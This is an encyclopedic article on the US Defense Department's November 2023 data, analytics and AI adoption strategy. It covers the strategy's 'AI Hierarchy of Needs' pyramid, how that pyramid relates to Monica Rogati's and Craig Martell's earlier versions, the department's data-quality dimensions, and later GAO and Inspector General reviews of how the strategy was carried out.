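# The Pentagon's 2023 Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy and Its "AI Hierarchy of Needs"

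## Earlier strategies and the origin of the pyramid, 2018 to 2023

The US Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is a plan for bringing data, analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) into every part of the department, from business offices to combat units. Analytics here means turning raw data into statistics, charts and dashboards that managers and commanders can act on. The department published the plan on 2 November 2023, with a foreword by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary. The plan's goals support a pyramid called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs", which has good data at the base and Responsible AI at the top. The plan replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy, and took much of its vocabulary from them. The department issued a new AI strategy in January 2026.

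The Department of Defense (DoD), which its leadership has called the Department of War since 2025, consists of many large organisations that it calls components. The 2020 DoD Data Strategy lists them as the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (which direct operations in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as cyber), and the defence agencies and field activities.

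A single rule for every component of the Department of Defense (DoD) is hard to write because the components have different missions, answer to different laws, and assign oversight of data and AI to different kinds of office. Some have orderly data and plenty of computing power, while others work over low-bandwidth battlefield connections. DoD calls this arrangement an "enterprise of enterprises." A department-wide order tends either to stay general or to fit some components badly, so each of DoD's strategies had to settle what to run centrally and what to leave to the components.

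### The 2018 AI Strategy and the 2020 Data Strategy

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018. The Department of Defense released an unclassified summary the following February, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department argued that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, and that failing to follow would leave the United States with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". The uses it described were fairly modest: analysing imagery, warning aircrews of hidden dangers, predicting which aircraft parts would fail, and taking over repetitive office work.

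The focal point was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DoD's chief information officer set up in June 2018, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. The center's own teams would build AI for a few pressing problems, and it would supply a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services for everyone else. DoD later described the 2018 strategy as a case for "centralized infrastructure", which is accurate for the common foundation. But the strategy's summary also predicted that the most important uses would come from experiments by troops far from any central office, and it presented the shared infrastructure as a way to make those experiments possible.

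Poor data soon hindered the center's work. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, its first director, had previously led Project Maven, DoD's programme for analysing drone video with AI. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s AI Problem Is ‘Dirty’ Data* (2019), he rejected the slogan that data is the new oil: "I treat it as mineral ore: There's a lot of crap." DoD had the data it needed, but the center first had to find and clean it. By early 2021 the center had shifted from building its own AI to helping components build theirs. An official there told Breaking Defense (2021) that the staff had learned over two and a half years that components mostly needed "enabling services", such as shared tools and streamlined contracts for hiring companies to clean data and test code.

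DoD's data officials had meanwhile reached a similar diagnosis. In the 2020 Data Strategy, the department admitted that it did not manage data well enough to give commanders trusted, usable data in real time. People often had to bridge the gaps between systems by hand, which added delay and error. To address these problems, the strategy set out seven properties that all DoD data should have, known by their initials as VAULTIS.

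| Property | What a user can do with the data | One sign of progress that DoD chose |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Locate it | DoD has catalogued all its data sources |
| Accessible | Retrieve it | Software can fetch it through documented standard interfaces |
| Understandable | Recognise its content and context | Data elements follow a comprehensive data dictionary |
| Linked | Use the relationships between data elements | DoD uses globally unique identifiers |
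| Trustworthy | Rely on it for a decision | A record of its origin stays attached to it |
| Interoperable | Read it the same way its producer does | Every system has a data exchange specification |
| Secure | Count on protection against unauthorised use or changes | DoD fully audits access and use |

Besides the engineering work, the strategy asked staff to move from withholding information from anyone without a "need to know" to a "responsibility to provide", with broad sharing as the default. The strategy also predicted that labelled data for training AI, and the models built from it, would increasingly become DoD's most valuable digital assets. Each component was to write its own measurable plan, and the DoD Chief Data Officer and a council of data officers would oversee the work. By the end of 2020, DoD had separate strategies and staffs for AI and for the data that AI depends on.

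### Ethical principles and the Responsible AI Pathway

In February 2020 DoD had also adopted five ethical principles for AI. An advisory panel had proposed them the year before, and its reasoning is in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* has the official wording of most of them:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
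- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and they can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: DoD can detect unintended consequences and can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", in the wording that the British research network AQMeN reproduced in *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

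The five principles are short and general, and a programme manager could agree with them all without knowing what to do next. DoD tried to make them more practical in June 2022 with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. According to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), the Pathway runs to 47 pages and has six tenets. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, product development and buying, requirements checks, the workforce, and the wider community working on Responsible AI. The tenets are divided into 64 lines of effort, which are blocks of work with goals and estimated timelines.

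The components' Responsible AI leads had a year to report to the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) on exemplary uses, best practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk. Craig Martell, the CDAO's first chief, told Congress in his *Statement for the Record* (2023) that the office led or took part in over 40 of the 64 lines of effort, but he did not say how many were finished.

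### One office for data and AI

Hicks created the CDAO out of four existing bodies: the JAIC; the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists for urgent problems; the office of the Chief Data Officer, which brought responsibility for the 2020 Data Strategy; and Advana (short for "advancing analytics"), a platform that pools data from across DoD and lets staff build dashboards on it. Defense News' *Pentagon's AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO's Martell says* (2022) dates the founding to December 2021, while Martell dates it to February 2022. The office reached full operation on 1 June 2022. By March 2023, Martell reported, Advana drew on more than 390 data sources, held almost two petabytes and had over 31,000 users. He also credited it with saving more than $11 billion through better auditability.

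The practical reason for the merger came from the JAIC's experience that an AI office without control of data spends its time looking for it. The CDAO's online self-description, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, gave a broader official reason, the rising strategic value of information for decisions at every level. It also promised several products before the end of 2022, including an integrated strategy for data, analytics and AI. That strategy came out in November 2023, most of a year late.

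Integrating the staffs took time, and in May 2023 Martell was still describing it as an "emotional" change that his office was working through, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CDAO Sets Sights on JADC2, Normalizing Data*. The office also had many AI projects to track. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and reviewed DoD's AI strategies in 2022, had counted more than 685 in the department as of early 2021.

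### Rogati's pyramid

The pyramid has a well-known predecessor in the technology industry. In 2017 Monica Rogati, a data science and AI adviser who had worked at the fitness-tracker company Jawbone, published *The AI Hierarchy of Needs* on HackerNoon for companies that wanted AI before they were ready for it. She based it on the work of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who argued in the 1940s that people generally attend to basic needs such as food and safety before higher ones such as self-actualisation, the fulfilment of their potential. Rogati's version puts AI at the top in place of self-actualisation, and replaces food, water and shelter with data literacy, data collection and infrastructure.

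Her pyramid starts with collection. A company has to record the events it cares about, such as clicks in an app or readings from a sensor. On the next level, the data has to flow reliably into storage where people can reach it. Analysts then explore and clean the data. They often discover at this stage that a sensor is faulty or that a software update made some events disappear, and they have to go back and repair the base.

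The fourth level is ordinary analytics. The company decides which metrics to track and starts labelling examples, such as whether each customer left, so that a model can later learn from them. The fifth level is experimentation, such as A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. At this level the company also adds a very simple model as a baseline, and Rogati warned that simple rules are surprisingly hard to beat. Deep learning and other advanced methods are at the top.

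The pyramid can obscure Rogati's warning against spending a year on infrastructure before using any of it. She advised companies to choose one narrow problem and build every level for it, as Jawbone did with sleep data before moving on to steps and food. She did not claim to have invented the comparison, and noted that the engineer Jay Kreps had already applied Maslow's hierarchy to data. Another data scientist had published a rival pyramid only days before hers.

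### Martell's hierarchy of needs

Martell came to DoD from this same industry, where he had led machine-learning teams at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft after teaching at the Naval Postgraduate School. In September 2022, a little over three months into the job, he told a conference that data was the base of his office's "hierarchy of needs", as reported by Buchaniec (2022) in *Pentagon artificial intelligence official says real data to guide work*. Metrics came next, then analytics, and AI only once the infrastructure was in place. He concluded that DoD should issue firm rules about data but leave AI development to many different companies and teams, because centralising it would waste the main strength of American industry and universities.

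This reflected Martell's view of what people in DoD wanted when they asked for AI. In December 2022, Defense News quoted him as "firmly convinced" that most people who request AI want "a really good dashboard that just tells them where their stuff is". He made much the same point in an interview for Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI ‘pixie dust’* (2022), saying that many offices asking for AI needed to understand their own data first. If he was right, DoD could meet much of the demand for AI with clean data and analytics, one level below the top of the pyramid. His evidence was his own conversations with commanders and officials, and he published no survey or count of requests.

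The fullest version before the strategy came out is in his testimony of 9 March 2023 to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. In the written statement Martell called the pyramid a "Digital Hierarchy of Needs" and divided it into four areas:

- Quality data, his top priority, meant data with the VAULTIS properties, in the care of managers who treat it as a product and keep adapting it to its users.
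- Advanced analytics was what commanders had requested most. Most of DoD's analytic applications had relied on data collected monthly or even quarterly, and senior meetings had run on PowerPoint slides.
- AI services meant what he called "scaffolding", the things a developer needs around a model, such as labelled data, catalogues of existing models and tools for testing.
- Key enablers were skilled people, faster purchasing and international partnerships.

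Martell put the enablers at the very bottom of the pyramid, beneath the data, when he spoke to the subcommittee, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024). He also told members that the pyramid was a "logical hierarchy" and that work on all the levels would go on at once. This anticipated the objection that, under a strict reading, troops would have to wait for AI until DoD had cleaned up its data, which might take decades. His position is close to Rogati's caution, but it makes the pyramid less useful for deciding what to fund next.

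The chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked Martell how Congress could fairly judge the office. Martell rejected counts of meetings or dollars spent. He suggested measuring how quickly users could put a new capability to work and how much of each combatant command's decision-making drew on data, but conceded that it was "still unclear" to him how to measure such things fully. Matt Gaetz, a Republican member, suggested that China was ahead in AI. Martell disagreed about algorithms and talent, but said that China was "doubling down" on high-quality data and computing power and that the United States had to get its data right.

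No direct evidence shows that Martell took the pyramid from Rogati. In the written statement, he traced it to his office's 2022 review of DoD's needs, existing technology and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. He named no outside author there or in his spoken remarks. The two pyramids are plainly similar, since both have data at the base, analytics in the middle and AI at the top, and both borrow Maslow's phrase. But the comparison with Maslow's hierarchy was already common among data scientists by 2017, so Martell could have picked it up from a colleague.

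Rogati's levels are steps in building one product, with a separate level for experiments, while Martell's describe the needs of a whole institution, including hiring and purchasing.

The pyramid's name is weak evidence of its origin at best. Martell spoke of a "hierarchy of needs" in 2022 and a "digital" one in March 2023, and he was still using the digital label that May, according to AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI*. In the November strategy, DoD called it the "AI Hierarchy of Needs", which is exactly Rogati's title. The only footnote in the passage introducing the pyramid cites DoD's own Responsible AI plan.

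## What the November 2023 strategy says

DoD's security reviewers cleared the strategy for publication on 27 June 2023, four months before Hicks presented it to reporters. It is 26 pages long, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023), and four of those pages are an appendix on data quality.

### The pyramid

The Department of Defense drew the AI Hierarchy of Needs with three layers:

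- Quality data is the foundation, because every analytic tool and AI system needs data that decision-makers can trust.
- Analytics and metrics come next. These are the basic models and visualisations that leaders need to understand their own field and the variables that affect results in it.
- Responsible AI is at the top. It means designing, building, fielding and using AI in line with the five ethical principles while still producing better and faster insights.

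Data governance (the rules and bodies that decide how DoD manages its data) supports the data and analytics layers. Assurance (testing, evaluation, validation and verification) supports Responsible AI. Enablers such as talent management surround the pyramid, whereas Martell had placed them at the bottom in March 2023. The only AI layer is Responsible AI, so the pyramid has no layer for a model that works well but breaks the ethical principles.

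The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), puts the same things in a single list of five needs: quality data, governance, analytics and metrics, assurance, and Responsible AI. Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption of new technologies* (2023) calls them "progressive tiers", which would mean that a component finishes its governance before it starts on analytics. In the strategy itself, governance and assurance continue alongside the layers.

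### Seven dimensions of data quality

The strategy keeps the VAULTIS properties, which mostly concern whether people can find, obtain, interpret and safely share data. A data set can do well on most of them and still contain wrong numbers, so Appendix A adds seven dimensions of quality, with sample questions for data owners.

| Dimension | What it means | A question for the data's owner |
|---|---|---|
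| Accuracy | Values match the thing they describe | How often do the values agree with reality? |
| Completeness | The expected information is there | Which fields are empty, and how often? |
| Conformity | The data follows agreed formats and rules | Does the format match the standard? |
| Consistency | A value appears the same way everywhere | Do other data sets disagree with this one? |
| Uniqueness | Each event has exactly one record | Are there duplicates? |
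| Integrity | The data's origin and history are known | Could someone tamper with the data on its way? |
| Timeliness | Data becomes available soon enough after the event | How often do users need an update? |

The appendix sets no minimum scores for data quality. DoD based quality on what users need and told each component to write its own guidance and metrics. This makes sense, since a week-old address is usually good enough for a payroll office, but a week-old position is useless for hitting a moving ship. However, two components can both report good data and mean different things by it. The CDAO later kept this approach in *Data Quality*, a set of self-assessment questions in which each organisation judges how complete its data is "for its intended use".

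### An invented example: spare parts

The strategy gives no worked example of the pyramid, so this one and its numbers are invented. An air base's database lists 60 fuel pumps for its helicopters. The squadrons use one pump every two days, and a new order takes 100 days to arrive.

The base checks the records against the shelves:

- Accuracy: 5 of the pumps are a different model with a similar part number, and do not fit.
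- Uniqueness: 10 entries are duplicates, because two systems recorded the same delivery.
- Timeliness: staff enter withdrawals ten days late, so 5 pumps in the records have already left the building.

The base really has 40 usable pumps. At the data layer, the harm is still small, and a mechanic might walk to an empty shelf.

The harm grows when the base builds a dashboard on the uncorrected records. The dashboard shows 60 pumps, enough for 120 days, so a planner who orders more today expects them to arrive 20 days before the stock runs out. But the base has only 40 pumps, which will last 80 days, so the helicopters will go without pumps for 20 days. With corrected records, the planner would see the gap and could pay for faster delivery or borrow pumps from another base.

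Next the base asks for a model that predicts shortages across all its parts, and engineers train it on five years of records. The base ran out of a part 12 times in those years, but in 9 of those cases the database still listed stock that did not exist. The training data therefore contains only 3 shortages, and the model learns that shortages are a quarter as common as they really are. Assurance testers could easily miss the error, because the model will look accurate if they grade its predictions against the same database. To catch it, they would have to compare the predictions with physical counts.

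Even with clean records, a model can fail. AFCEA's *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later* quotes Martell's 2024 warning that a model fails or gets worse when the future stops resembling the past. If a war doubled the flying hours at this base, the 40 pumps would last 40 days, but a model trained on perfect peacetime records might still predict 80.

### Decision advantage and the six goals

All this work is supposed to produce decision advantage, which the Department of Defense called a "competitive condition" with five outcomes. DoD listed them without definitions, so the explanations here follow ordinary military usage:

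- battlespace awareness and understanding, or knowing where forces are and what they are doing;
- adaptive force planning and application, or changing which forces go where as threats change;
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage);
- resilient sustainment support, which covers supplies and repairs, including the fuel pumps;
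- efficient enterprise business operations, such as budgeting and contracting.

DoD included office work because it thought advantage in war depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions by people far from the front line. The word "competitive" implies a comparison with an opponent, but the strategy provides no way to measure how quickly or well an opponent decides.

Six goals support the pyramid, and the one closest to its base is to improve data management by treating data as a product. The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a memorandum from the deputy secretary, had already ordered leaders to give all DoD data the VAULTIS properties. The strategy divides data management among subject areas, or domains, instead of giving it to one central team. Each domain has an owner, and product teams build and maintain data sets for the people who use them. DoD expected better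 quality, fewer redundant copies and lower storage costs over time, but conceded that the approach would not make the organisation less complex.

Such an arrangement is called a data mesh. The strategy does not use the term, but the CDAO's *Data Mesh Reference Architecture* (2024) quotes the passage on data products and describes it as "a direct call for a mesh". In the CDAO's design, a governance group sets common policies on matters such as security, documentation and classification. A team that meets these policies can register its data product in a catalogue, where other teams can find it and subscribe to it.

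Martell described the owner's job in February 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *'Fight tonight' vs 'Getting it right'*. Each database would have a product manager, whose performance rating would depend on how valuable the database was to its users. The data would stay with the people who understood it, and the manager would publish a standard interface and a point of contact. An expert in the subject, such as spare parts or missile targeting, would also have to label thousands of entries by hand before a model could learn from them.

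Under the infrastructure goal, DoD told leaders deciding whether to share computing platforms and services to consider how much their needs overlap with other components' and how complicated a move would be. Organisations with common needs should adopt a shared service quickly if the move is easy. Those with highly specialised needs should keep their own, as should those whose leaders find that the costs of consolidating outweigh the benefits.

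AI platforms are an exception to the test. Few people can customise AI systems to be safe and reliable, so DoD wanted components to centralise "certain AI development platforms" to make better use of their expertise. Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023) reports a rather different emphasis from Martell at the launch. He said that a central pipeline, meaning the tools that take a model from training to use, had made sense in 2018 because industry did not yet sell one. By 2022, he said, every major vendor did, so components could use whichever they needed if they followed common rules on monitoring models and on labelling and sharing data. The two positions are compatible if DoD centralises only a few platforms, but the strategy does not name them.

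The Department of Defense (DoD) set an order for acquiring software, called "adopt-buy-create", as part of its goal of strengthening ties with industry, universities and allies. An air base that needs a stock dashboard, for example, would first look for one that another component already runs. If it found none, it would put the problem to commercial vendors, under a contract that keeps DoD's rights to its data and avoids dependence on one supplier. It would write its own software only for a specifically military need that no existing product meets. DoD's example of such a need is real-time software built into custom hardware.

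The other three goals have looser mechanisms:

- To deliver capabilities for business and warfighting, designers work alongside users and find out early about limits such as poor bandwidth near the front. Tools that pass rigorous testing get a clear route to long-term funding and wide use.
- To strengthen governance and remove policy barriers, DoD relies on consensus and "minimally prescriptive" rules. Components name leaders for data and review their policies, including those on classification, and DoD tries to widen what it may release to others.
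- To expand digital talent, DoD mainly retrains its own people. It admitted that its infrastructure puts off candidates from the cutting edge of the private sector. Someone who knows logistics and has basic digital skills might therefore train as a data steward, and DoD promised to stop penalising people for unusual careers.

### The picture of military AI

DoD expected data, analytics and AI to become "nearly ubiquitous" in its systems. It also expected people and machines to work together, though the strategy does not specify which decisions people should keep making.

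The method is what software companies call agile development, in which developers release an early version, users try it in real conditions, and testers and subject experts help correct it. DoD wanted new versions in hours or days instead of months or years, and compared the change to replacing a heavily armoured force with a more manoeuvrable one. It argued that nobody can forecast these technologies well enough to eliminate the risks through planning, so it would manage those risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment", with each release removing a little more risk.

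This argument is convincing for tools whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a dashboard miscounts fuel pumps, a mechanic reports it and the next version is better. In a kill chain, the first mistake may kill the wrong people, and a later correction can't undo that. DoD promised "risk-adjusted" governance and thorough testing before wide adoption, but it did not specify which systems it should adopt more slowly, or by how much.

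Hicks was more cautious about large language models when she launched the strategy. According to Breaking Defense, she said most commercial systems built on them were not yet mature enough to comply with the ethical principles, which was required for operational use. She also said DoD had found more than 180 cases in which such tools could help under supervision, including debugging software and assessing battle damage.

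### What DoD left out

The strategy contains no budget figures, numerical targets for its goals or scenarios of a future war. It also does not identify particular AI systems that would defeat an opponent. Martell defended that choice in the Department of Defense press release, saying that "what wins today might not win tomorrow". He thought DoD should instead improve the organisation so that its people could keep fielding new tools. That is a good reason not to name weapons, but it does not explain the missing targets. DoD could have set a date for cataloguing its most important data sets without predicting anything about technology.

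The strategy also doesn't discuss autonomous weapons. The word "autonomy" appears only in the title of another document, although fast kill chains are one of the strategy's five outcomes. This is probably because DoD had a separate directive on autonomous weapons, which it had updated in January 2023.

The omission of generative AI is harder to explain. Hicks told reporters that the strategy included updates for it, DefenseScoop reported, but the term never appears in the text. DoD cleared the text before it set up Task Force Lima, its generative AI group, in August 2023, but ChatGPT had already been public for almost seven months at the time of clearance. In written testimony in March 2024, Martell presented the strategy's general wording as a strength, saying it would help DoD adopt whatever technology disrupted the industry next.

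The CDAO separately commissioned a fictional scenario. In *Defense Data*, Singer and Cole (2023) wrote an imaginary GAO report from August 2028 that explains an American defeat in the South China Sea the year before. In the story, the strategy never takes hold. Managers withhold maintenance data because they fear for their budgets, so planners have outdated figures for how many strike aircraft can fly. Other managers label most of their data as low quality to avoid blame for it. The story identifies a plausible weakness in the data-product idea, which is that an owner who takes the blame for errors and gets little credit for sharing has good reason to share as little as possible. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence of what would happen.

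### Does the pyramid set an order?

A pyramid suggests building from the bottom up, and DoD warned in the appendix that without an organised approach, components would struggle to reach the data quality that AI requires. But DoD also wanted tangible results soon and expected to improve data "through use", which requires people to use the data while it is still poor.

DoD's answer was to field something simpler first. Its example is a user who asks for an advanced decision-support model that can repeatedly run what-if cases. That user could get a plain dashboard in the near term, learn the current situation from it, and come back with better questions. If a dashboard on the air base showed 60 pumps but mechanics could find only 40, their complaints would soon show the data's owner what to fix, and the middle layer of the pyramid would help repair the bottom one.

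Martell's earlier impression was that most people who ask for AI want a dashboard, and by 2024 he was saying that good data and a good dashboard could satisfy 80% of the demand. AFCEA quoted the figure but reported no survey behind it. Starting with a dashboard works less well for some military uses. A drone that has to recognise ships needs a model trained on thousands of labelled images, and a dashboard can't recognise the ships while that model is being developed.

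Martell thought the tension remained. In February 2024 he told a conference that a large faction in DoD cared only about being ready to "fight tonight", Breaking Defense reported. If that were all that mattered, he said, data quality would matter little, and DoD could buy a separate system for each urgent problem. DoD had done this for decades, and the systems could not exchange data. The following month Martell told Congress that his office had to balance an "inherent tension" by delivering some tools quickly while building shared foundations.

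The CDAO's later guide for organisations, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, expands the pyramid into topics and calls their order "one recommended sequence" that organisations may change. This fits Martell's "logical hierarchy" of 2023. A component can still use the pyramid to find out why a model is failing, by checking the analytics and data beneath it.

### The machinery for carrying it out

The Department of Defense put the CDAO in charge of implementation, working through the CDAO Council. The council's members are deputies or vice chiefs, or their representatives, from the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, the National Guard Bureau and the main policy and budget offices. On some issues, the council recommends decisions to more senior groups under the deputy secretary.

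Each component had 60 days from publication, until 1 January 2024, to name the team or office responsible for the strategy. This was the only deadline for a specific task. Components did not have to copy the CDAO's structure, and they could adapt their plans to their circumstances, including how mature they judged their data to be. Martell told reporters that the services had "wildly different needs" and that he would allow wide variation, as long as others could find, access and share the data.

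The CDAO was to review the strategy every year and report the results through the council, so the recipients would include the leaders of the organisations under review. DoD also promised performance indicators based on outcomes, drawn where possible from automated data, but did not yet specify them. The CDAO would first publish further guidance, which Martell expected within a few months, describing only how the CDAO, the council and the components would agree on what to measure.

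## Reception and implementation, November 2023 to early 2025

### The launch

Hicks's main argument for the strategy was speed. She said in the Department of Defense press release that AI could help commanders make faster and more accurate decisions, which could be decisive in deterring or winning a war. According to Defense One's *DOD's new AI and data strategy gives industry a challenge*, her example was the war in Ukraine, which she thought showed that a military needs very good data and has to get it to the people who fight, supply and command.

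Hicks treated safety as part of the same argument, because "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". Most commercial language models did not meet her standard for operational use. Defense One attributed this largely to data, since DoD cannot control what goes into a product such as ChatGPT. The 180-odd possible uses DoD had found for such tools included producing verifiable summaries of open and classified texts. Hicks said some of the uses were already more than notional.

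Outside experts had been urging the military to become "AI-ready" by 2025. Hicks told DefenseScoop that the strategy was a key part of reaching that goal, but that DoD could not accurately forecast its progress while funding from Congress was unpredictable.

Martell was more worried about DoD's suppliers. His decision to let components use vendors' AI pipelines left DoD more dependent on how those vendors handled data. If each component picks its own vendor and the vendors keep the data in closed systems, nobody else can find or use it, and the data mesh fails. Martell called this "our biggest challenge". He said his talks with Palantir, Google, Oracle and Microsoft had been fruitful and that everybody was on board. That was his account, and companies have a commercial reason to keep data in closed systems, since a customer that cannot easily move its data is more likely to renew its contract.

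### Outside views

Breaking Defense (2023) quoted one outside analyst in its launch story, Klon Kitchen of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, who discussed President Biden's executive order on AI rather than the strategy. Biden had issued the order three days before the launch. Kitchen expected it to change DoD's purchasing because anyone selling AI models to the department would have to meet the order's new standards.

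The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, had studied the same obstacles that the strategy was meant to remove. Its paper *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* draws on dozens of interviews with current and former officials, allies and companies. The paper covers military AI projects in general rather than the strategy itself, but it contains a good argument against relying too heavily on the pyramid.

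CSIS gave the example of a factory that makes 10 car engines and 100 wheels a month. If a new AI system triples the output of wheels, the factory can still build only 10 cars, because engines are the bottleneck. CSIS lists six inputs to an AI project: a mission problem worth solving, data, computing and network access, skilled people, user feedback, and a budget. Better data therefore helps only when data is the bottleneck.

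CSIS also cited a Ukrainian example but drew a different lesson from Hicks. Two volunteer engineers working directly with an army unit took only weeks to build a tool for spotting camouflaged targets, while DoD software routinely takes years. CSIS blamed much of the difference on bureaucracy and structure.

CSIS agreed that data is often the bottleneck. A system that classifies satellite images needs tens of thousands of labelled examples for each type of object. Project Maven spent $257 million a year and had 400 people labelling data, according to a former official. But most of its images came from deserts in Africa and the Middle East, and the system would need more work to be as useful elsewhere.

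### Guidance for the components

The CDAO emailed its implementation guidance to data leaders across DoD on 12 March 2024. (Its own letter gives the year as 2023, evidently by mistake.) The guidance described a working group that would choose performance measures, write a work plan and report to the CDAO Council at the end of each fiscal year. People from 44 DoD organisations attended the group's meetings in March and May. That spring, the council had not yet received the measures.

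In its 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, the DoD Inspector General found that the plan was still a draft in June 2024 and warned that the CDAO might be unable to oversee the strategy without an approved plan. The CDAO replied that the plan needed no separate signature because Hicks had already signed the strategy. It then supplied a final version, and the Inspector General closed the related recommendation.

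The dispute was partly about form, which matters in an organisation this large. Although an unsigned email is enough for offices that want to cooperate, reluctant offices can more easily ignore it.

The CDAO also conceded that the Inspector General had made a "credible claim" that DoD might not be getting the full benefits of AI. It asked the evaluators to attribute uneven adoption to DoD's "organizationally siloed structure," but they refused because they had not gathered evidence on that. They had also planned to examine the CDAO's AI products but narrowed the work to strategy and policy, so their report does not assess the quality of those products.

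Components could also check themselves against the pyramid with the questions in the CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*. These are some of them, in simplified form:

- Data quality: do we have labelled or representative data for continuous AI training?
- Data management: how do we catalogue and classify our data?
- Infrastructure: can we process and store as much data as AI development requires?
- Workforce training: how will we raise AI literacy, including among senior leaders?
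- Responsible AI: is there a clear line of accountability for what an AI system produces?
- Oversight: did we consult a lawyer at the outset?

The questions are sensible, and the one about accountability is more practical than the ethical principle behind it. But each organisation assesses itself, so an air base that has never checked its records against its actual stock could report in good faith that its data is complete. The CDAO page on oversight links to an executive order from January 2025, so the office was still maintaining the site after the change of administration.

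Some components aligned their own plans with the 2023 strategy. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of DoD's communications, did so in its data strategy for fiscal years 2025 to 2027. This shows that the agency's planners were paying attention to the 2023 strategy, but not that the agency's data improved.

### Task Force Lima

DoD learned more about its bottlenecks from Task Force Lima, its generative AI group. Over 12 months, the group analysed hundreds of tasks that AI might speed up or improve. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, told reporters, including DefenseScoop's, that the group had sorted the tasks into 15 areas, from command and control to healthcare records.

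The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes many promising uses for language models, along with their familiar faults. The models invent facts, cannot explain their answers and have security weaknesses, and methods for testing them are limited. The task force wanted leaders to use the models only for suitable tasks.

Units that had begun pilots also ran into practical limits. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. DoD's buying procedures suited hardware better than software that changes constantly, and its process for approving programs on military networks was too slow for the new security risks. The task force recommended provisional approvals for language models on the main cloud services, licences for the best commercial models, and test teams inside the pilots.

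None of the four key findings concerns the quality of DoD's own data, probably because a commercial language model is already trained, so a unit can use it to draft a memo or debug code without cleaning up its records. The pyramid's order matters again once the model has to answer from those records. A chatbot connected to the air base's faulty database would report 60 pumps as fact. Much of the early work, though, lacked computing power, skilled people and permission to use the software, which supports CSIS's point about bottlenecks.

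The task force also worried about staff pasting sensitive information into public chatbots. To give them an alternative, it recommended wider access to secured experimental tools such as NIPRGPT, which the Air Force had built for DoD's unclassified network.

The CDAO recommended closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices. Plumb announced the closure on 11 December 2024, along with a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The cell would start with $100 million from the 2024 and 2025 budgets, according to AFCEA. An official news story carried by the 315th Airlift Wing describes pilot projects in four of the 15 areas, two military and two administrative.

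### What GAO wanted, and what satisfied it

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022) had found that DoD's nine AI-related strategies and plans did not fully describe the money they needed or the risks they involved. DoD's list of AI projects was also incomplete, partly because it left out classified work. DoD accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations.

| What GAO asked DoD to do | What DoD did |
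|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Published the 2023 strategy |
| Set procedures for reviewing its AI strategy | Put an annual review in the March 2024 guidance |
| Plan its inventory of AI projects and spending | Gave the White House budget office a roadmap |
| Define outcomes and performance indicators | Named outcomes in the strategy and described a process for indicators in the guidance |
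| Plan the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared development platform | Merged key parts into Advana and later ended support for the platform |
| Agree on common AI terms | Issued a lexicon in September 2023 |
| Define each organisation's role in AI work | Issued a CDAO charter in November 2024, but not the fuller directive |

GAO later closed the first six recommendations, and for three of them it relied on the strategy or its guidance. These closures are good evidence that DoD issued documents, but weaker evidence that it fixed the problems. GAO accepted that the strategy covered data, governance, performance and monitoring, which overlap with the features of a comprehensive strategy. But GAO had originally complained, among other things, about missing information on resources, and the 2023 strategy has no budget figures.

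The recommendation on roles was still open in August 2026. The CDAO's charter was due in June 2022 and came out more than two years late. The Inspector General found that in the meantime the CDAO and DoD's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four offices that the CDAO had absorbed, and the draft replacements dealt with only six of those documents. DoD moved the CDAO in August 2025 and had to revise the charter again. Officials now expect to finish by April 2027.

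Six weeks after the strategy came out, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a separate audit of the workforce, found that DoD also could not identify exactly who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. DoD had defined AI work roles but had not assigned anyone to enter them in its personnel systems or set a timetable for doing so. It therefore could not reliably forecast how many people it would need, which is a serious problem for a strategy that aims to expand digital talent.

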